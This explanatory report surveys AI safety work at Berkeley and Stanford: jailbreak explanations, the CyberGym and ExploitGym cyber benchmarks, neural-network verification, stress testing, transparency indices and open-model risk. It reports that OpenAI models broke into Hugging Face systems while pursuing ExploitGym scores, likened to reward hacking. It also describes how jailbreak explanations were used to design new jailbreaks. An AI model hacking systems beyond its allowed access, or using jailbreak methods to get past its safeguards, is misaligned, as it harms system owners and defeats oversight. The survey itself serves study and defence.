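The other is that a model's abilities generalize more widely than its safety training. A model first learns from an enormous variety of text, and the later safety training covers much less. The model may therefore be able to answer an unusual request that it has never learned to refuse. The cleaning robot had a similar problem in the factory, except that its skills failed there too, while the model's skills still work and only its caution is missing.

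The two explanations call for different remedies. If safety training is too narrow, developers can broaden it, but they have to keep doing so as models learn more. A larger model could be easier to jailbreak if its abilities grow faster than its safety training. If objectives compete, developers can give safety more weight, but the model will probably also refuse more harmless requests.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt used their explanations to design new jailbreaks and found that existing ones also exploited competing objectives. This is good evidence that the explanations are useful, but it doesn't prove that they describe what happens inside a model, since a prompt may work for several reasons at once.

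### CyberGym

Song co-directs the Berkeley Center for Responsible Decentralized Intelligence and considers cybersecurity one of the biggest areas of AI risk. In *CyberGym* (2025), she worked with Wang, Shi and other Berkeley colleagues to test whether AI agents can reproduce known security flaws in real software. An agent here is a language model that can run programs and use the results to decide what to do next.

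The test uses 1,507 flaws that Google's automated testing service found in 188 open-source projects, which had already fixed them. The agent receives a short description of a flaw and the code from before the repair, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. Experts need about five hours to do this from public reports.

A computer can score the answers by running the agent's input on the unrepaired and repaired versions of the program, with a tool that stops the program when it misuses memory. The agent succeeds if the unrepaired version crashes and the repaired one doesn't. If both crash, the agent has probably found a different flaw.

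Claude Sonnet 4 did best in the main comparison, with a success rate of 17.9%. On a random subset of 300 tasks, GPT-5's success rate rose from 7.7% with minimal reasoning to 22.0% with extensive reasoning. Models tuned for ordinary programming tasks scored 2% or less. Success rates were statistically similar for flaws that became public before and after a model's training data ended, which suggests that the models had not simply memorized the answers.

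The agents also found nine flaws that nobody had reported. Wang and colleagues identified them from 35 inputs that crashed both the repaired programs and their latest versions. The flaws had existed for at least 969 days on average. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 then found another 25 when the team had them search 431 projects without any description of a flaw. This is strong evidence that the test measures an ability that matters in practice.

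CyberGym went from very hard to nearly solved in little more than a year. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives scores of 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, both 2026 models. By August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 84.5%, according to TrendAI, a security company that reported an even higher score for its own system. These results are not strictly comparable, because the software around a model and the number of attempts also affect scores.

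The group has since made harder tests. In *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to find a flaw without a description, prove that it exists and repair it without breaking the program. The test has 920 tasks from 139 projects. In an easier version, the agent already has an input that triggers the flaw and only has to make the repair.

| Model and spending limit per task | Repairs a flaw it is shown | Finds, proves and repairs a flaw |
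|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, $10 | 87.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, $10 | 83.0% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, $10 | 84.1% | 37.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no limit | 85.8% | 62.6% |

Opus 4.6 improved by almost 25 percentage points on the full task when the researchers removed the spending limit. In the original CyberGym, OpenAI's o4-mini did poorly partly because it kept stopping for user confirmation. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless, since an attacker may have more money or better software than the testers.

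All the models were better at repairing a flaw they had been shown than at completing the whole task, which is encouraging for defenders. However, Shi and colleagues noticed that a small fraction of the repairs only blocked the crash and left the underlying defect in place. Song (2025), in *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*, argued that attackers still have the advantage because they need only one working flaw, while defenders have to fix them all, and hospitals take an average of 471 days to install repairs. On this view, better automatic repair would help only if organizations installed the repairs much sooner.

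Song has also worked on this subject with Stanford researchers, including Percy Liang, Dan Boneh and Daniel Ho. Their joint paper BountyBench (Zhang, Ji et al.) tests agents on 40 flaws for which organizations had offered rewards.

### Do these tests speed up AI development?

A test that shows what models can't yet do also gives developers a target. *UL2* (2022), a paper on a new language model from Google, reported that the model scored 39.2% on MMLU, beating several others, and treated the score purely as a measure of ability. A critic could reasonably argue that MMLU helped companies build stronger models at least as much as it made any model safer.

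*Safetywashing* (2024) makes a broader version of this complaint. It compares safety benchmarks across dozens of models and finds that many scores rise with general ability and with the computation used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety. The paper proposes that safety research aim at goals that are empirically separable from general ability.

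MMLU and CyberGym would both do badly by this standard. But scores on a test of a dangerous ability should rise as models become more dangerous. Such a test helps if people act on the results, for example if a high score leads a company to restrict a model or warn software maintainers. Anthropic and the Chinese companies behind the Kimi and GLM models have used CyberGym in system cards, the documents in which developers report what they tested before a release. A public test also lets outsiders compare models without relying on each company's private methods.

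However, people also use the same scores as advertising. TrendAI promoted its product with its place on the CyberGym scoreboard. Song's own center, Berkeley RDI, wrote in its *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) that it was "excited to highlight" an OpenAI cybersecurity model's progress on the test. This makes some sense for a model sold to defenders, but it also encourages developers to raise the score.

As a precaution, CyberGym's creators used only flaws that projects had fixed at least three months earlier, and they reported new flaws to the software's maintainers before publishing details. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their later work may make agents better at finding flaws and make attacks easier. They argue that the world urgently needs good measurements because attackers already use AI.

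This defense is stronger for CyberGym than for MMLU, since it is hard to name a safety decision that depended on a model's knowledge of college chemistry. Nobody knows how much CyberGym sped up the rise in scores, but much of the rise would probably have happened without it, because AI companies had commercial reasons to improve their models' programming. The objection mostly doesn't apply to *Jailbroken*, since a model can become much more capable without becoming harder to trick. However, a paper on jailbreaks can also teach people to make them.

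A benchmark loses much of its value as a warning once most leading models do well on it. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, scores on many of the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to the maximum, so the tests did not show that the released version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing attacks. Researchers then have to build a harder test, which gives developers a new target.

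The harder test can also be risky to run. *ExploitGym* (2026) has 898 cases in which an agent must turn a known flaw into a working attack. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were trying to solve it in July 2026 when they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Seeking a high score in ways the testers never intended is close to what Amodei and his co-authors called reward hacking ten years earlier.

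### Professors with company jobs

Anca Dragan of CHAI is also director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In July 2026, the page *Anca Dragan* from FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that Adam Gleave founded, listed her in that job and as a Berkeley associate professor. She is on leave from Berkeley and leads the teams responsible for the safety of Google's Gemini models, according to a less authoritative profile, me.sh's *Anca Dragan*. Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). It is unclear whether Dragan's role has changed since.

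Dragan's move could bring Berkeley's ideas into products that a very large number of people use. She can also work on models that no university could afford to train, and if she returns, she will bring that experience to her students. While she is away, she has less time for the campus. She still co-wrote the 2025 AssistanceZero paper with Laidlaw, so her company job did not end her work with Berkeley students. But a professor on leave will probably take fewer new students, which would leave CHAI even more dependent on Russell.

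The job may also make it harder for Dragan to criticize Google in public. Employees can disagree strongly with decisions they don't control. Alex Turner, a former CHAI postdoc, resigned from Google DeepMind over its Pentagon contract, according to Shapira in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. A professor with a permanent post to return to could probably resign more easily than most employees.

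Pieter Abbeel's outside work has less to do with safety. In 2017 he and three of his students founded the robotics company Covariant. Amazon hired Covariant's founders in August 2024 and licensed the company's technology. In December 2025 Amazon put Abbeel in charge of its work on large language models. He remains a Berkeley professor. CHAI lists AI safety last among six subjects of his current research, after several kinds of machine learning.

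Abbeel's students have an advisor who knows how a large company builds its models and probably has good contacts for jobs, but they share him with a demanding employer. His membership in CHAI doesn't show that safety guides his work at Amazon, which is mainly interested in more capable models.

BAIR is an umbrella for professors who run their own research groups. Abbeel became a co-director in 2016, and CHAI's page lists Dragan on its steering committee. Amazon and Google have each sponsored the laboratory through the BAIR Open Research Commons and employed someone who helps run it.

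Researchers have good reason to accept such ties because research on large models is expensive. The first CyberGym paper alone used more than $40,000 of paid access to companies' models and 1,000 hours on advanced AI chips. Company money and computing let students run experiments they otherwise couldn't. The risk is that professors and students avoid questions that would embarrass a sponsor or a likely employer. This would be hard to detect because researchers don't announce which projects they decided not to start.

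Public funding offers some protection from company influence. The National Science Foundation supported CyberGym, and the UC Noyce Initiative, a University of California research program, supported CyberGym-E2E. Companies were more closely involved in ExploitGym, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as well as at Berkeley and other universities. According to a footnote, the academic authors developed the design and methods. That is a sensible safeguard when companies help write a test of the kind of model they sell, though it leaves open how much they influenced the interpretation of the results.

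## The Stanford Center for AI Safety and the verification of neural networks

Most researchers at the Stanford Center for AI Safety are engineers who want evidence that an aircraft, car or robot is safe before anyone relies on it. The center probably opened in 2018, the year given in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, though a wiki is a weak source. It certainly existed by the time Stanford launched HAI, because the university's announcement named it as a partner. *Stanford launches new Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Conley, 2019) dates that launch to March 18, 2019.

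Two of the center's three directors, Grace Gao and Mykel Kochenderfer, are professors of aeronautics and astronautics. Gao works on navigation, and Kochenderfer works on decision-making under uncertainty. His work at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, before he came to Stanford, led to ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and recommends maneuvers. The third director, Clark Barrett, is a computer scientist who writes programs that decide whether a set of mathematical conditions can all be true at once.

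The Stanford Center for AI Safety's early leaflet, *Affiliates Program*, lists only four professors: Barrett, Kochenderfer, the verification specialist David Dill and the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh. A later version lists 15, including Steve Luby, a co-director of SERI. In February 2026 the center listed Torc Robotics and the consulting company Accenture as its core corporate members and IBM and GE Global Research as sponsors, alongside supporting donors and government agencies.

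On October 23, 2026, the center's *Our People* page listed 39 graduate students. About 29 of them work on robots, aircraft, navigation or verification, and four work on language models or alignment. The other six study subjects such as misinformation and how people interact with AI. The page describes each student's topic in a few words, so some of these classifications are judgment calls, such as including a student who studies the large models that control robots among the 29. Some entries may also be out of date, but probably too few to explain the seven-to-one ratio.

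### How to prove something about a neural network

Testing shows how a system behaves on the inputs tested. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a stated property for every input in a given range. The difference matters for aircraft because distances, angles and speeds vary continuously. Engineers had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but untested inputs always remain between the tested ones.

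*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that proving a network correct first requires a precise mathematical definition of "correct." An engineer might require that the network never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and within a certain distance. The verifier then searches for an input that breaks this rule. Any input it finds gives the engineer an example of the error, and if it shows that no such input exists, the rule always holds.

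The difficulty comes from the network's units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU has two phases, active and inactive. It is linear within each phase, and computers can solve linear problems efficiently.

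Take a network with a single ReLU that computes y = ReLU(x) − 0.5x, where x can be anything from −1 to 1. To prove that y never exceeds 0.5, check both phases:

- **Inactive (x ≤ 0):** ReLU(x) is 0, so y = −0.5x. This is largest at x = −1, where y = 0.5.
- **Active (x ≥ 0):** ReLU(x) is x, so y = x − 0.5x = 0.5x. This is largest at x = 1, where y is again 0.5.

These two cases cover every one of the infinitely many inputs, so the proof is complete. If the engineer had claimed that y never exceeds 0.4, the verifier could have returned x = 0.9 as a counterexample, since y is then 0.45.

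A quicker method is to bound each part separately. ReLU(x) is at most 1 and −0.5x is at most 0.5, so y is at most 1.5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it adds the maximum of ReLU(x), which occurs at x = 1, to the maximum of −0.5x, which occurs at x = −1. The choice between quick, loose bounds and slow, exact case analysis comes up constantly in verification.

Two units have up to four combinations of phases, and 300 units have up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, which is too many for any computer to check one by one.

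### Reluplex

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, found a way to avoid most of these cases. The team, all at Stanford, included Dill and Kochenderfer. Their program extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for problems made up of linear equations and inequalities. It works roughly like this:

1. The program gives each ReLU two variables, one for the value that goes in and one for the value that comes out. It lets the two disagree for a while.
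2. It looks for values that satisfy all the linear conditions, including the ones that describe a violation of the property.
3. If a ReLU's output doesn't match its input, the program corrects one of them, then repairs any conditions that this breaks elsewhere.
4. If it has had to fix the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into an active case and an inactive case.

The program also keeps narrowing the range of each variable. In the small example above, if x could only be between 0.2 and 1, the unit would always be active and the program would not need to split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled the phase of all the others. When a case leads to a contradiction, the program can work out which earlier guess caused it and undo several splits at once.

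Verification can still be slow in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

They tried Reluplex on ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu can advise "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to either side. Its developers had stored this advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern that it was too large for certified aircraft hardware. The developers were exploring replacing the table with 45 small networks that needed less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network had five inputs, six hidden layers and 300 ReLUs.

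Reluplex first competed with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, with a limit of four hours for each. It answered all eight, and the slowest took 93 seconds. The best of the other solvers answered three. The team then tested ten more realistic properties, including these:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
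| No "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| "Strong right" when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | Proved for 1 network | 5.4 hours |
| Only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left" | Counterexample in 1 network | 11 hours |
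| No strong turn when vertical separation is large | No answer for 1 network | Ran out of time |

The first property took about 1.5 million splits over the 41 networks, a tiny fraction of 2^300. The counterexample confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and the team planned to retrain that network.

The time also depends heavily on how wide a range of inputs the proof must cover. For one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 would never alter the advice, and four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1.

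Reluplex received the 2024 award of CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification, according to the Stanford Center for AI Safety. Its successor, Marabou, began as a complete rewrite with its own engine for linear problems. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes the current version and cites more than a dozen papers that used the tool. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the original algorithm to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

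### How large a network can anyone verify?

An annual competition now compares verification tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams ran their tools on 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the next round, in Lisbon, which compared tools on speed and on the scale they could handle. Haoze Wu, who helped organize both rounds, is on the Stanford center's list of graduate students.

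Neural network verification is practical only up to roughly 10 million parameters, according to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of hidden flaws in networks. Above that size, verifiers run out of time or produce bounds too loose to prove anything. The limit is approximate because a narrow question about a large network can be easier to answer than a broad question about a small one.

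An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters if its 300 units are spread evenly over its layers. The limit in the survey is about 750 times that, so the field has made real progress since 2017. But the largest version of GPT-3, from 2020, already had 17,500 times as many parameters as the limit.

Language models are hard to verify because of the range of their inputs as well as their size. An aircraft's situation fits into five numbers, each with a known range, while a language model accepts almost any text. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) can receive about 10^470 different prompts of 100 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model, without looking inside, may have to try every one. The paper therefore recommends proofs about restricted sets of prompts that follow a formal pattern.

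Researchers have proved a few very narrow claims about language models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) modified a model about the size of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and verified one small circuit inside it that closes quotation marks. The proof covers 1,280 prompts, and verifying a whole language model is explicitly outside the paper's scope. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) aims to verify larger networks, using methods that developers use to spread large models over many chips. Adding chips helps, but not enough if the number of cases doubles with each additional unit in the network.

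### What a proof is worth

The argument for verification is that it covers inputs nobody thought to test, such as the ring positions that defeated KataGo. Russell wants this kind of guarantee. If someone had proved that KataGo never loses a large group of stones in such positions, an attacker could not have found one where it did, however long they searched.

The case against verification is that nobody can write down the property that matters most. In Stanford University's *Advancing responsible AI in high-stakes environments* (2025), Kochenderfer says that safety in aviation has a physical meaning: "we want to avoid metal hitting metal." A chatbot should explain why striking flint with a knife makes a spark but shouldn't give detailed instructions for a bomb, and no formula separates the two. "Do not deceive people" and "do not resist correction" are even harder to express as conditions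 on a network's outputs.

Even the ACAS Xu engineers had trouble specifying correct behavior. One of their ten properties said that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks it tested. The team then decided the behavior was acceptable, because the networks were designed to favor repeating their previous advice. So the rule was wrong, even though experts had written it for a simple system with five possible outputs. Finding such a mistake is useful, but if the networks had happened to satisfy a bad rule, the proof would have been valid and still given false confidence.

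A proof about a network also does not cover the rest of the system. Katz and colleagues did not prove that an aircraft following the network's advice will avoid a collision, because that also depends on how both aircraft move. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. The team added checks to keep rounding errors small but acknowledged that these did not guarantee a correct answer. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested tools that check a network's actual code, and those tools solved less than 10% of the problems involving whole networks.

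These objections are much more serious for a general-purpose assistant than for a component with a narrow job. One way to avoid them is to verify a language model's output instead of the model itself. Barrett spoke about verifiable code generation at the center's 2025 meeting. A program has an exact meaning, so a checker can prove that it meets a specification regardless of how the model wrote it. Someone still has to write the specification, but this is far easier for a task like sorting a list than for a property like honesty.

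### Searching for failures with adaptive stress testing

When a system is too complicated to prove safe, engineers can look for its failures in a simulator. If the system fails once in a million runs, random trials take a million runs on average to find one failure. Adaptive stress testing, which Kochenderfer and colleagues developed for aircraft collision avoidance, uses a learning program to find failures faster.

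The learning program controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as wind, sensor errors and the movements of other aircraft. It gets a reward when the system fails and some credit for a near miss, and it loses points for unlikely disturbances. Over many runs, it learns which disturbances lead to failure and looks for the most likely sequence of them. If x₁, …, x_T are the disturbances at each step and p gives their probabilities, the program tries to maximize log p(x₁) + … + log p(x_T) among the sequences that end in failure.

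Suppose a drone crashes if two independent sensor errors occur, each with a probability of 1 in 100, or if five independent gusts occur, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The probability of both sensor errors is 1 in 10,000, and that of all five gusts is 1 in 100,000. The search should therefore favor the sensor errors, which the engineers would probably fix first.

Unlike a verifier, this method doesn't need to look inside the system, so it works on systems of any size. But finding no failure doesn't prove there are none, and the results are only as good as the simulator. The method still needs a definition of failure. A crash is easy to define, and in harder cases people can judge examples after the fact, which is usually easier than writing a general rule in advance.

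### Language models and agents

The center is now applying this method to language models. Houjun Liu, a master's student whom Kochenderfer advises, presented a poster on a tool called ASTRA-RL, according to the agenda in the center's *Annual Meeting 2025*. The program in the center's *SAFE Annual Meeting 2026* lists his October 5, 2026, talk on using adaptive stress testing to make language models safer, more secure and less deceptive.

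With a language model, the disturbances are prompts, and a failure might be a threat or a lie. The preference for likely disturbances then becomes a preference for prompts that ordinary users might write. This is a sensible way to find accidents, but it is less useful against jailbreaks, because attackers may use very unlikely prompts.

Other recent work concerns how to evaluate these systems. At the 2025 meeting, Allie Griffith argued in a poster that lopsided evaluations of AI agents undermine companies' claims about productivity. Max Lamparth, a postdoc, presented a set of realistic mental health cases, annotated by clinicians, as an alternative to testing models on medical exam questions. Kochenderfer, whose Schmidt Sciences project addresses the same problem, told Stanford University that AI researchers had given relatively little attention to rigorous evaluation before deployment.

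Guest speakers at the Stanford Center for AI Safety have shifted toward language models faster than its students have. In 2025 the industry speakers came from companies such as Waymo, NVIDIA and Torc, and most of the 13 posters were about vehicles, navigation, robots or mathematical methods. The 2026 program featured Dave Orr, head of safeguards at Anthropic, and Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, head of safety at the language model company Cohere. Another speaker was to discuss attacks that use several AI agents at once. In September 2026 the center's home page still didn't list language models among its five research areas, although its brochure for prospective sponsors did.

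## Governance and transparency research at Stanford and Berkeley

The Stanford Center for AI Safety is a small part of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which also includes the Center for Research on Foundation Models and groups that study the digital economy and regulation. HAI funds research by professors in all seven of Stanford's schools and trains officials and executives. Stanford's main AI laboratory joined HAI in 2025, and HAI merged with Stanford Data Science in 2026. The computer scientist James Landay directs the combined institute, according to HAI's *About* page. Fei-Fei Li, the founding director, now advises Stanford's president on AI.

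Stanford HAI took in $36.2 million in its 2025 financial year, about 15 times the yearly value of CHAI's last large grant. Gifts and other income made up 83.5% of the total, and most of the rest came from its endowment. HAI spent $34.5 million, including $12.6 million on research and $10.5 million on operations.

Much of HAI's policy work is teaching. In the 2024–25 academic year, 25 congressional staffers attended its boot camp on AI and 44 California state staffers attended a one-day version. Another 1,234 policymakers from 80 countries took a free online course. HAI also placed eight students in Washington, some in Senate offices.

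### How HAI and CRFM think about harm

Stanford HAI's guiding idea is that AI should augment people rather than replace them. Most of the harms it studies are ones people already experience or expect soon, such as lost jobs, unfair medical algorithms and invasions of privacy. In HAI's *On Independence and Influence* (2019), John Etchemendy, then a co-director, wrote that professionals need to distinguish "genuine risks from the fears of science fiction." In 2026 HAI still presented its work as an alternative to the extremes in the public debate.

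Very little of this work addresses loss of control. None of the research highlights in HAI's latest annual report is about it, although the institute includes the Stanford Center for AI Safety and its few alignment students. HAI showed more interest in September 2026, when it published a discussion in which three Stanford professors considered self-improving AI systems and whether a kill switch would make advanced AI safer.

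CRFM, which Percy Liang has led since it opened in 2021, studies foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. Its first report had a section on safety and alignment, among many others on subjects such as law, inequality and the environment. CRFM also runs HELM, which tests many companies' models in the same way. In 2024–25, HELM tested 78 language models on five safety datasets, which mainly cover harms such as fraud, harassment and discrimination.

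CRFM is also concerned that a few companies make decisions that affect everyone while outsiders know very little about them. This is somewhat relevant to loss of control, since outsiders can't judge a danger that a company doesn't disclose.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

CRFM started the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023 with researchers at MIT and Princeton. The index measures how much a company discloses about its main model and about how it builds and sells that model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) describes the third edition, which took a year to produce. Alexander Wan, the first author, was at Berkeley.

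The process has five steps:

1. The researchers write 100 indicators, each worth one point. In 2025, 34 were about what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 were about the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 were about what happens once people use it.
2. They ask companies for a report on their main model. Of the 23 they contacted in 2025, seven agreed. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public information, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. The remaining ten, including Microsoft and Apple, got no score.
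3. Two researchers score every indicator separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.
4. Each company sees its scores with the reasons for them and has a week to send a first reply. It can correct a mistake or disclose something new.
5. The researchers settle the final scores and publish them with the reports.

The right of reply makes a large difference to companies' scores. In 2025, companies clarified or updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. Replies correct errors and make new information public, but the process also favors companies that put more effort into it.

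To get the point for risk thresholds, for example, a company has to disclose what level of risk it would consider unacceptable, such as a level that would lead it to cancel a release. Seven of the 13 companies did so. The researchers score only the disclosure, so a company can get the point even if its threshold is reckless.

A company can also earn some points by admitting that it lacks the information and naming whoever has it. This is fair to a company that rents its computers and doesn't know how much energy they use. But a company with a high score may not have disclosed everything the public wanted to know.

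The 2025 results on risk were poor. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when the model came out. Three disclosed how well their safeguards worked, and none gave outsiders enough information to repeat those tests. No indicator specifically covers loss of control, but outsiders would need this kind of information to judge whether a company was prepared for it.

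### Did companies become less transparent?

The average score rose sharply in 2024 and fell almost as sharply in 2025:

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers collected public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Same indicators, but companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Mostly new indicators; seven companies submitted reports |

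Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change in method. Companies could report information they had never published before, and on average they did so for 16.6 indicators. The public gained this information, but the rise doesn't show that companies would have disclosed it without the researchers' request.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers kept only nine indicators the same, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. They also made some of the indicators stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

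Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also added four companies, scoring DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so their addition accounts for roughly half of the 17-point fall.

Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta lost 29 points, while Amazon, which faced the same new indicators, lost only two. Mistral lost 37, though it had also stopped submitting its own report. The share of contacted companies that submitted a report fell from 74% to 30%. Companies clearly cooperated less, but the 17-point fall greatly overstates the drop in disclosure.

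The third edition was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on it. That edition therefore does not cover companies' disclosures about the models they released in 2026.

### The marginal-risk argument about open models

Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and run the model on their own computer. Critics of open models worry about misuse because the developer can't see what people do with a downloaded model or take it back, and because users can remove its safety training.

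Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, Rishi Bommasani of CRFM and colleagues responded in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the risk an open model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. If a model gives instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, releasing it may add very little risk.

In their framework, Kapoor and colleagues ask critics of open models to identify a threat, describe the existing risk and defenses, and then show what risk the open model adds. They also ask critics to consider how easily people could defend against the new risk, and to state their assumptions. They found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps.

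Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to the discovery of software flaws. Attackers and defenders already had automated tools for this, such as programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs, and many companies paid outsiders to report flaws. There was little evidence that open models helped attackers much beyond what existing tools offered, and defenders could use the models too. They concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time.

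Suppose attackers would find 100 usable flaws a year with existing tools and 110 with an open model. The model's marginal contribution is 10 flaws. If defenders use the same model to repair 15 of the 110 before anyone exploits them, the release has made people safer.

The argument sometimes counts against open models. Kapoor and colleagues also found that open image models had made fake sexual images of real people much easier to produce, and they considered the marginal risk substantial.

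The rapid rise in scores on Berkeley's CyberGym test shows that the conclusion about software flaws is outdated. The models with the best scores were closed, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models only about four months behind on average. Mozilla supports open models and may want the gap to look small, but it cites a similar figure from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

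Defenders could use closed models during those four months to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good open model. However, four months is much too short for many organizations, including the hospitals in Dawn Song's example.

The short gap also makes it harder to choose what to compare an open model with. When a strong open model appears, a closed model with similar abilities usually exists already, but its developer can refuse requests and close accounts. Wan and colleagues note that several companies said they needed safeguards to bring biological risks down to an acceptable level before releasing a model. An open model adds the risk that those safeguards were preventing, even if it has no new abilities. The fair comparison is with the closed model as people can actually use it, including any jailbreaks that work.

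If each new open model makes attackers only slightly more effective than the last one did, every release can look harmless even though the total increase over several years is large. To catch this, governments could compare each new model with a fixed baseline as well as with the latest rival. The marginal-risk method can accommodate both corrections, and it still helps people avoid blaming AI for dangers that already existed. But its users have to keep redoing the comparison as models improve.

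### What Berkeley's risk-management profile requires

Jessica Newman directs work on AI security at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, which is part of the School of Information. The center's *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) gives developers practices for managing risk. It builds on a voluntary framework from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology.

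Suppose a company is developing a model that is much better at programming than its last one. To follow the profile, it should:

- identify foreseeable uses and misuses, such as attacks on software, and work out whether any could be catastrophic;
- set limits in advance on the risks it will accept;
- have testers try to find dangerous abilities and get around the safeguards;
- keep track of serious risks even if it can't measure them yet;
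- decide at each major stage whether to continue, and reduce the risks or stop if they exceed its limits;
- report the risks it finds to people inside and outside the company.

If the company plans to release the weights, it should first offer the model through a service it controls. It should release the weights only once it has seen no substantial harm for long enough to be confident in its safeguards.

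This is more cautious than the marginal-risk argument, mainly in where it puts the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues want critics to show that an open model adds risk, while the Berkeley team wants developers to show that a release is safe enough, because they can't undo it. The Berkeley approach is more convincing for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, since waiting for evidence of harm could allow great damage. For a model that is clearly weaker than existing open ones, the extra delay would achieve little.

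The profile also goes further than the transparency index because a company has to act on its limits as well as publish them. However, it is voluntary, and it is unclear how many developers follow it. The Berkeley team has tested it on models already released by companies. In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, published in Tech Policy Press, the team called for mandatory standards and for regulators with enough authority and money to enforce them.

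The center explicitly works on catastrophic risk, and its newest profile relates more directly to loss of control. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), Newman and five colleagues published the 67-page profile for AI agents in February 2026. It covers systems that make decisions independently and may pursue their own subgoals.

### Who has used this work

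Wan and colleagues write that the 2023 index influenced the transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act. This is the team's own account, and lawmakers might have included similar rules anyway.

There is better evidence that the index changed what companies disclose. Sixteen companies had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to protect their models' weights from theft. An earlier study found that by the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did this. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed their measures, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because of the index. The comparison is rough because the two groups of companies differ.

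HAI researchers, including Li, also contributed to a 2025 state report on frontier AI. Li had opposed the vetoed California safety bill SB 1047. HAI says the report informed the debate that led to a later law, SB 53.

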